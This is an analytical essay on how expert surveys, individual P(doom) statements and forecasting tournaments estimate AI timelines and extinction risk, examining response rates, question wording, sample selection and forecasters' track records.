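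Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference participants and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. Two were from the most-cited group and expected human-level AI earlier than that group's average, while the third, from the conference, gave mixed answers. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but they admit that three people are too few for a confident judgment. The comparison also didn't cover how dangerous non-respondents thought human-level AI would be.

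The design was still right. AI Impacts has suggested something similar, paying some people far more than $50 to see whether the results change. Surveying a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents, with enough money and persistence to persuade most of them to answer, would reveal more about whether respondents are representative than sending another 10,000 ordinary invitations.

### The same test for skeptical figures

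People who doubt that powerful AI is close favor a survey by AAAI (2025), which questioned its members and wider community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Landymore reports in *Tip the Scales*, an article for the news site Futurism, that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. Landymore calls this a "resounding rebuff" to the technology industry. The title of The Decoder's article, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, attributes the result to the whole profession rather than the 475 respondents, and refers to language models rather than all current approaches.

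The objection that most researchers did not answer applies at least as strongly to AAAI's 76 percent figure as to the extinction figures. Even at the response rate AI Impacts achieved, 76 percent of respondents would tell us only that the share in the whole community was between 11 and 96 percent. AAAI reports that 67 percent of respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about 20 percent were students. Academics who cannot afford the largest computers may have more sympathy for other approaches than people at companies that have invested heavily in scaling. But a breakdown by employer cannot show whether researchers who doubt scaling were more willing to reply than those who believe in it.

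The AAAI majority could survive a fairly large difference in response rates. Doubters made up 76 percent of respondents, so they would have to be more than three times as likely to answer as everyone else not to be a majority of the community. The 51 percent majority on the AI Impacts control question would disappear if that group were even slightly more likely to answer than the rest.

The two results are also compatible. A researcher can think that scaling will fail, that another method will eventually work, and that the outcome could be terrible. Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist when they answer the five-outcome question, so doubts about scaling need not lower their answers.

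A small sample adds to the uncertainty. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered, about 10 percent. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Chance alone could move that figure by about eight points either way, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

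About 9 percent of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program in which Field carried out the study. They were far more worried than the others, but academics and industry staff also leaned toward agreement on average. Field accepts that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and skeptics less likely, and reports the three professions separately to limit this bias. The separate results show how much the safety researchers affect the total, but they cannot correct for skeptical academics who never replied.

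## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

Even if every researcher on the mailing list had answered, the figures would depend on the wording of the questions. In the AI Impacts surveys, changing the wording moves one forecast by almost seventy years. In an experiment with members of the public, asking about human extinction in a different way produced an estimate several hundred thousand times smaller.

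### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The ESPAI has two questions about when machines will outdo people at all work, and each respondent is randomly assigned one of them. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave forecasts for HLMI, which requires machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labor, which requires that people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

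HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event. A surgeon's job includes examining patients, reading scans, operating and talking to families. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, a hospital doesn't need a person for any part of the job. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the years that hospitals might take to buy the machines should not count. Coordinating the tasks in a job is also a task, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after.

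The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one round. Grace and colleagues calculate a combined date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This method did not create the gap, because Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found it in the answers people had typed in.

| What respondents estimated | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labor |
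|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labor) | 50 percent | 10 percent |

The top three rows come from a random half of the respondents and the bottom three from the other half, and their answers also differ. Researchers asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave only 30 percent for the next 20 years and reached 50 percent at 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues get 17 years from the first format and 34 from the second. They do not know which is more accurate, so they weight both equally. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore combines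 two estimates, roughly 2040 and 2057.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the labor forecast is so much later, but they suggest several reasons. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This can't explain much by itself, because researchers would have to be almost certain of such a disruption to lower a 30 percent chance within 20 years to 2 percent.

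The questions that came just before the labor question are a more plausible explanation. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

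Others may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it explains the date of 2116 by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Specialists wrote that review, so a researcher partway through a fifteen-minute survey could misread the question too. AI Impacts could test each of these explanations by changing one feature at a time for a random part of the sample.

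The 69-year gap between the wordings is more than five times the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. The change over time is still the sounder finding, because it compares answers to the same question. The labor forecast also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116, and so did the forecasts from both answer formats. Even the later HLMI forecast, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. Researchers clearly expected powerful AI sooner than they had a year before, but it is much less clear when they expected it.

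### When a part seems likelier than the whole

The extinction questions have a similar problem, since the control question drew a median of 10 percent and the broader any-cause question only 5. A single person who gave both answers would be implying a negative probability for every other route to extinction:

```
any cause = loss of control + all other routes
5 percent = 10 percent      + (minus 5 percent)
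```

Different people answered the two questions, but a computer divided them into groups at random, so the two groups should hold almost the same opinions. Grace and colleagues give a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 people asked the broad question and 19.4 percent for the 661 asked the narrow one. Given how widely the answers vary, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. In 2022 the medians were also 5 and 10 percent, and the means were 15.7 and 20.5 percent. Some researchers would evidently have given a higher number if they had been asked the narrower question.

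When the same person gives both answers, psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story more probable than the general category that contains it. The phrase "future AI advances" may bring to mind new medicines as well as disasters, whereas a question about humans losing control already describes how things go wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The survey also doesn't show which median is closer to what researchers would say after thinking about both questions. They might raise the lower number or reduce the higher one, so the 5 percent headline could be too low or the 10 percent headline too high.

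Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2 percent to 14.4. Researchers may think nearly all of the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The difference is bigger when the same people answer in two formats. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent on the five-outcome question, but the respondents' answers to the three extinction questions averaged almost 17 percent. This is probably because the five-outcome question made them share 100 points among the outcomes. The two figures can both be right, since the extinction questions also cover disasters caused by AI weaker than HLMI, but few researchers can have meant that weaker AI accounts for so much of the risk.

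The question's format also affects the apparent trend. On the five-outcome question, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of people giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. On the any-cause question, the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. A journalist could have reported that researchers' fears had dropped by a third in a year or that they had not dropped at all. The 2022 any-cause mean is based on only 149 people, so chance could have moved it by about 3.5 points either way. AI Impacts calls its result robust because all the medians are 5 or 10 percent, but the medians do not show these differences.

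### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The largest wording effect in this debate comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for comparison with its forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked 912 college graduates for the probability, in percent, that humans would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

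In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

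The median participant's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is fifty times less likely than dying from lightning. That is a drop by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

Karger and colleagues changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. Reading about lightning and presidents could put very small numbers in people's minds, and a request for a percentage could suggest a number between 1 and 99. Separating the two effects would require four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two answering as "1 in X", with one group in each pair seeing the examples.

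The "1 in X" form also has faults. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on how people understand numbers, warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. The review covers people reading probabilities, but someone supplying the X could make the same mistake. The review still considers frequencies more useful than percentages for chances below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can easily write "1 in 1,000,000", but would have to type 0.0001 if asked for a percentage.

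AI Impacts asks for percentages, so critics have wondered whether its 5 percent would also drop sharply if the question were worded differently. Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt it. Researchers who had a tiny number in mind but felt obliged to enter a whole one would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many also answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be strange if all of them had meant tiny probabilities. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable. Finally, people who have thought about the subject for longer should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but the respondents who had thought most about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

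The points about typing 5 show that researchers probably did not round up a tiny number, but that answers only part of the worry. The college graduates typed 5 percent too, and many of them must have given a minuscule chance later. A better explanation is that they had no settled number and were guided by the form. Grace's argument from longer thought is more relevant, though people already worried about AI may be the ones who choose to think about it. Her point about reliability is the strongest, since ten examples that include very rare events can pull an estimate too low as easily as a percentage box can pull it too high.

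AI researchers work with probabilities, so they should be harder to sway than the public. Grace and colleagues suggest this too, but accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale". Even a much weaker effect would matter. If the change of form lowered researchers' estimates by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, their 5 percent would become 1 in 15,000. AI Impacts could test for the effect by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample.

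### The 3 percent who worry most about extinction

The 2024 poll by University College London (UCL) sought researchers' views on AI without asking them for probabilities or other predictions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People who regard talk of extinction as a distraction often contrast this figure with the 5 percent from AI Impacts.

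To find researchers, the UCL team collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since January 2020 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. It sent two reminders and did not pay respondents. The list is broader than that of AI Impacts because researchers can post a paper on arXiv without getting it into a leading conference. It also includes people from other sciences who only use AI.

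The response rate depends on which questionnaires count:

| Counted as a response | UCL number | Share of invitations | Closest figure for the 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6 percent | 18 percent |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3 percent | 14 percent |
| Kept for analysis | 4,260 | 4.3 percent | 15 percent |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, the highest of the three figures for their survey, while AI Impacts gives the lowest, 4 percent. The ESPAI's response rate was 2.3 to 3.5 times as high, depending on the measure. Not everyone the UCL team kept for analysis answered the question about worries, so the 3 percent figure is based on 3,718 answers, from 3.7 percent of the people invited.

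One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of these answers, the team revised them into 51 codes, and coders then assigned up to three codes to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). About 126 people (3.4 percent) mentioned existential risk. The percentages in the full table add up to about 137, so coders often found more than one worry in an answer, although the question asked for "one thing".

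The number also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk, although the ESPAI control question combines all three. Together the three codes add up to 8.4 percent. The share of people with at least one of them could be lower, because one answer can have several codes, but it cannot be below 4.0 percent. Not all of these people feared a catastrophe. One answer under alignment and control was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. A researcher who did fear a catastrophe, such as an AI-designed plague, might have been counted under malicious use instead.

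Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is much blunter.

Even with perfect coding, the 3 percent would not contradict a median of 5 percent, because the UCL figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a probability. In a group of 100 researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, three might worry about extinction most, while the other 97 worry most about fake videos, lost jobs or biased software, which already do harm. The UCL survey would then report 3 percent and AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent, and both would be correct.

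The ESPAI itself supports this reading, because its respondents also put misinformation near the top when asked about concern. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven possible harms deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79 percent.

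The two figures don't conflict logically, though a critic could fairly object that someone who truly believed in a 5 percent chance of extinction would name it as their greatest worry. Worry depends on how soon a harm will come and how easy it is to picture, as well as on its size and probability, so many people could hold the belief and still name something else. Many researchers may also hold their 5 percent loosely and not have thought of extinction until a survey raised it. Belief in powerful AI may matter too. In the UCL results, 5 percent of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The ESPAI's five-outcome question, by contrast, requires everyone to assume that HLMI will exist.

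The two teams have criticized each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty and disagreement. They also note that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, focuses on existential risk. Their criticism of forecasting is reasonable, and AI Impacts largely shares it. But they go too far in saying that the survey leaves no room for other framings of concern, since it includes the question about eleven harms. The spread of answers around the median also shows a great deal of disagreement.

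AI Impacts objects to the UCL survey's low response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the lack of transparency about how the team chose people to survey, and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires. It was responding to the team's first account of the results, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper answers the complaint about transparency by describing how the team built its list. It also states that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which would explain the exclusions. The complaint about bias still stands. The team's two reminders probably helped a little, but O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare respondents with non-respondents, and they assume some self-selection.

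### What several wordings can repair

AI Impacts asks several versions of its questions, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on the wording. A trend is also more convincing when it appears in every version, as the move toward earlier dates did in 2023.

Averaging the results from different wordings helps only if some wordings produce answers that are too high and others produce answers that are too low. All four ESPAI questions that mention extinction ask for percentages. If asking for percentages draws answers that are too high, all four results are too high, and their agreement is no evidence against this. Adding more wordings also can't make up for the missing answers of researchers who never opened the survey.

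An average can also match the views of very few respondents. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and labor forecasts, using medians instead of means, and estimated a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2073. But when the labor forecasts are extended to 2080 or 2100, they form two large clusters, with some respondents almost certain that full automation will have happened by then and others almost certain that it won't have. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and advises against reporting any single date. He suggests reporting a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

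Survey designers could show respondents what their answers imply. A researcher who typed 5 percent would see that this means 1 in 20, see a few other risks of various sizes for comparison, and be able to change the answer. Someone who gave a different answer for loss of control would see both numbers side by side. This would remove some contradictions within each person's answers, although the choice of comparisons could still push estimates up or down.

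Every extra wording also gives journalists and campaigners another number to choose from. Grace and colleagues gave the HLMI and labor forecasts equal prominence, but Adamczewski found evidence that others have reported the earlier HLMI date far more widely.

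## Individual estimates and forecasting panels

Some of the most quoted figures on AI risk come from one person answering an interviewer. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People interviewed often give a number without specifying the outcome, the deadline or the conditions, whereas survey respondents at least answer the same question.

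These figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post drew more than 110 million views. The article also lists estimates by four other people:

| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
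| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10 percent | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10 to 20 percent | Extinction, in Axios's words | None in Axios, 30 years in another report |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | Up to 20 percent | Unclear | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

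Only Hubinger stated both an event and a deadline himself. In a post quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Reporters altered this claim almost immediately. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "greater than" sign and added the condition "without proper safeguards". If there were a 50 percent chance of having such safeguards, and they removed all the danger, a 10 percent risk without them would mean a 5 percent risk overall. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's remark about the end of the decade, and the headline attributes both to Coxon.

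Amodei gave his figure at a public event in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his P(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he replied, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go really badly and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Because the two add up to 100, with no room for outcomes in between, he was probably dividing the future roughly in two, not estimating the chance of extinction. Windows Central nevertheless took the figure as the chance of AI "dooming us all". Musk's figure is even vaguer. Neither Axios article quotes him giving the number, though the 2025 one quotes him saying that AI will most likely be good.

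Hinton has given similar numbers for several different events. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind about an AI apocalypse, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV's *"10-20% Chance...": 'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity* presents this as the chance of extinction within thirty years and as an increase from his earlier 10 percent. In 2025, TechSpot quoted him giving the same range for AI systems taking over, which people could survive, and calling the estimate "just a wild guess". In another interview, summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years and described such numbers as "all just gut feelings".

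In 2024 Hinton also put the existential threat much higher, at "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction. He explained at the time that he doesn't usually say this because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent allows for the opinions of everyone he knows. Because the lower figure already blends his own view with other people's, averaging it with other experts' estimates counts some of those experts twice.

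Hubinger's estimate is the lowest in the table, but it may be the most alarming. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent in a decade would become 27 percent over thirty years, which is above Hinton's whole range. On the same assumption, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over thirty years would mean only about 3.5 to 7 percent in the first decade. The risk probably isn't constant, since it depends on when very powerful AI arrives, but the calculation shows how misleading it can be to compare estimates without their deadlines. Hubinger also chose the narrowest event, the death of all humans. Anyone who gives that a probability above 10 percent must give at least as high a probability to things going really badly.

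Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving such estimates at all. When Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that a job title can lend a number unearned authority. But "a serious risk" might mean one in a thousand or one in two, and readers can at least tell from Hubinger's number how large a risk he meant. Axios suggests that inside AI companies a 10 percent P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, it means "far too likely to ignore", and readers should not treat it as exactly twice someone else's 5 percent.

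Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic, his employer, does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people behaves as intended. This statement deserves more weight than his percentage because he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, while no one is in a position to know the odds of extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

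The organizers of a forecasting panel can ask everyone about the same event and deadline and make them defend their numbers. The most elaborate panel on extinction risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI and on other threats, such as engineered diseases.

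The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organizers offered money for persuading others. Because forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked for decades, the organizers also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

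Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The experts' median estimate is eight times the superforecasters'. The experts differed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower. The answer format may also matter, since the public gave much lower estimates when asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

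Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. According to the tournament's own report, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think few people changed their minds because there was little evidence to persuade them. They read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, with no quantitative models behind it. Alternatively, most participants may have already heard the main arguments and made up their minds. In either case, one group's median is no more "the result" of the tournament than the other's.

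Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk, because the forecasting community overlaps with communities that worry about extinction. Such a bias may exist, but it can't explain why the superforecasters gave such low numbers. Without it, their estimates would have been even lower, and the gap with the experts might have been wider.

When there is little evidence, as with AI risk, the easiest way to predict other people's answers under reciprocal scoring may be to guess the conventional number. Researchers found that the method worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts about Covid-19 policy, but there participants who worked harder could find relevant evidence. Now that the institute has published its medians, participants in a future tournament could copy them.

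### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to last three years. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the questions will be settled within a few years, so the institute can check who was right.

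An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Which scenario has come true will be partly a matter of opinion, so the institute asked participants what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

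Readers objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that changes will be so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 23 percent, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23 percent chance.

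The possible range is wider, because an answer of 23 percent is compatible with any probability from 0 to 46 percent that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". A forecaster who saw a 46 percent chance of half the panel choosing "rapid", and otherwise expected no votes for it, would also answer 23. A second problem with the original report was that panelists will pick the scenario that fits *best*, so they could choose "rapid" even if no AI had written a great novel.

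The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much harder to fit into a headline.

For the April and May 2026 wave, the institute wrote a question that avoids the problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that participants first gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then gave a year, assuming that this happens. The median expert answers were 80 percent and 2050. The heading above these results omits the assumption and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at only 40 percent (half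 of 80 percent). Judging by the panel's other answers, the date by which that person would see an even chance is in the late 2050s.

The estimates of LEAP's superforecasters have moved closer to those of its experts. In both 2025 and 2026, participants estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved in nine months. The most likely reason is that both groups watched AI improve. But a large impact could be good or bad, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence about whether the two groups would now agree on extinction.

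### How the choice of people drives the number

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to human survival, surveyed the attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and no one answered below 5 percent. The organizers point out that attendees had probably already concluded that these risks deserve special attention.

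The question behind the 25 percent did not mention AI, which matters when the figure is quoted as a P(doom). Respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic, although most of them probably had AI mainly in mind. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 gave higher numbers still. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eighty-nine of them completed matching questionnaires before and after the talk, and their median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described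 experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people may feel pressure to report a higher risk just after hearing such a talk.

Respondents to the Harvard question also had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This excludes futures in which governments step in, so their answers should be higher than they would be without that assumption.

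| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3 percent |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5 percent |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25 percent |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies are unimpeded | None | 40 to 60 percent |

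The medians differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some of that comes from differences in events, conditions and dates, but two comparisons better isolate the effect of who answered. Superforecasters and AI experts differed eightfold on the same tournament question. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of them heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media posts by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, while 38 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent on a very similar ESPAI question.

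The more worried groups may still be right. People who fear a catastrophe are more likely to go to a talk about it or build a career on preventing it, but people who study a danger may also learn that it is worse than others think, and a group's median estimate can't show which explains its worry.

### Whether track records help

Forecasters who have been right before may deserve more trust when they estimate the risk of catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

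Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. The median researcher in the ESPAI's 2024 round did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Those are seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, a LEAP panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

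Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some were informal, so his ranking is not a controlled test. Many of the errors may also share a cause. He explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. A group that expected it to last would look skilled on many questions because of one good guess.

Epoch AI's review is more systematic because everyone answered the same questions in advance. Some of the results were:

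| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Top score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Top score on Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
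| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The forecasters predicted the results of most tests of AI ability well, but were worse at predicting AI's effects in the world. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. If people predict test scores better than consequences even one year ahead, good forecasts of test scores are a weak reason to trust their views on a far larger consequence decades away.

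This group was both unusually worried and unusually accurate about FrontierMath, but that does not show that worried people are better forecasters. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A year of results could not show which of these two views was more accurate, even though the timing of HLMI is much closer to the subject of the questions than extinction is.

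Track records do bear on one part of a P(doom), the chance that powerful AI arrives within the forecast period. The other part is the chance that such AI then kills everyone. Suppose a superforecaster multiplied a 38 percent chance of arrival by a 1 percent chance of extinction after that and got 0.38 percent. If recent progress persuaded this person that arrival was certain, the estimate would rise to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 3 percent. To go higher, the superforecaster would have to raise the chance of extinction after arrival, and forecasts of test scores or revenue have little bearing on that.

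Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring is very bad at revealing who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never answers below 1 percent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too high. If the two forecast different sets of events, showing reliably which was better with a common scoring rule would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. If they forecast the same events, it would take roughly 100,000, still far more than most people could make in a lifetime.

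They also argue that scoring can encourage forecasters to give higher probabilities, because one popular rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Extinction reverses this incentive because no one would be left to impose the penalty. Forecasts could be scored only if humanity survived, and the lowest estimate would then score best.

Better forecasters will not automatically solve these problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Questions about extinction are very different from traditional ones.

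Even if humanity is alive in 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which group's estimate was better. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62 percent chance of survival and the experts' median 97 percent. Someone who had trusted the two estimates equally would be justified in raising their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50 percent to only 50.7 percent.

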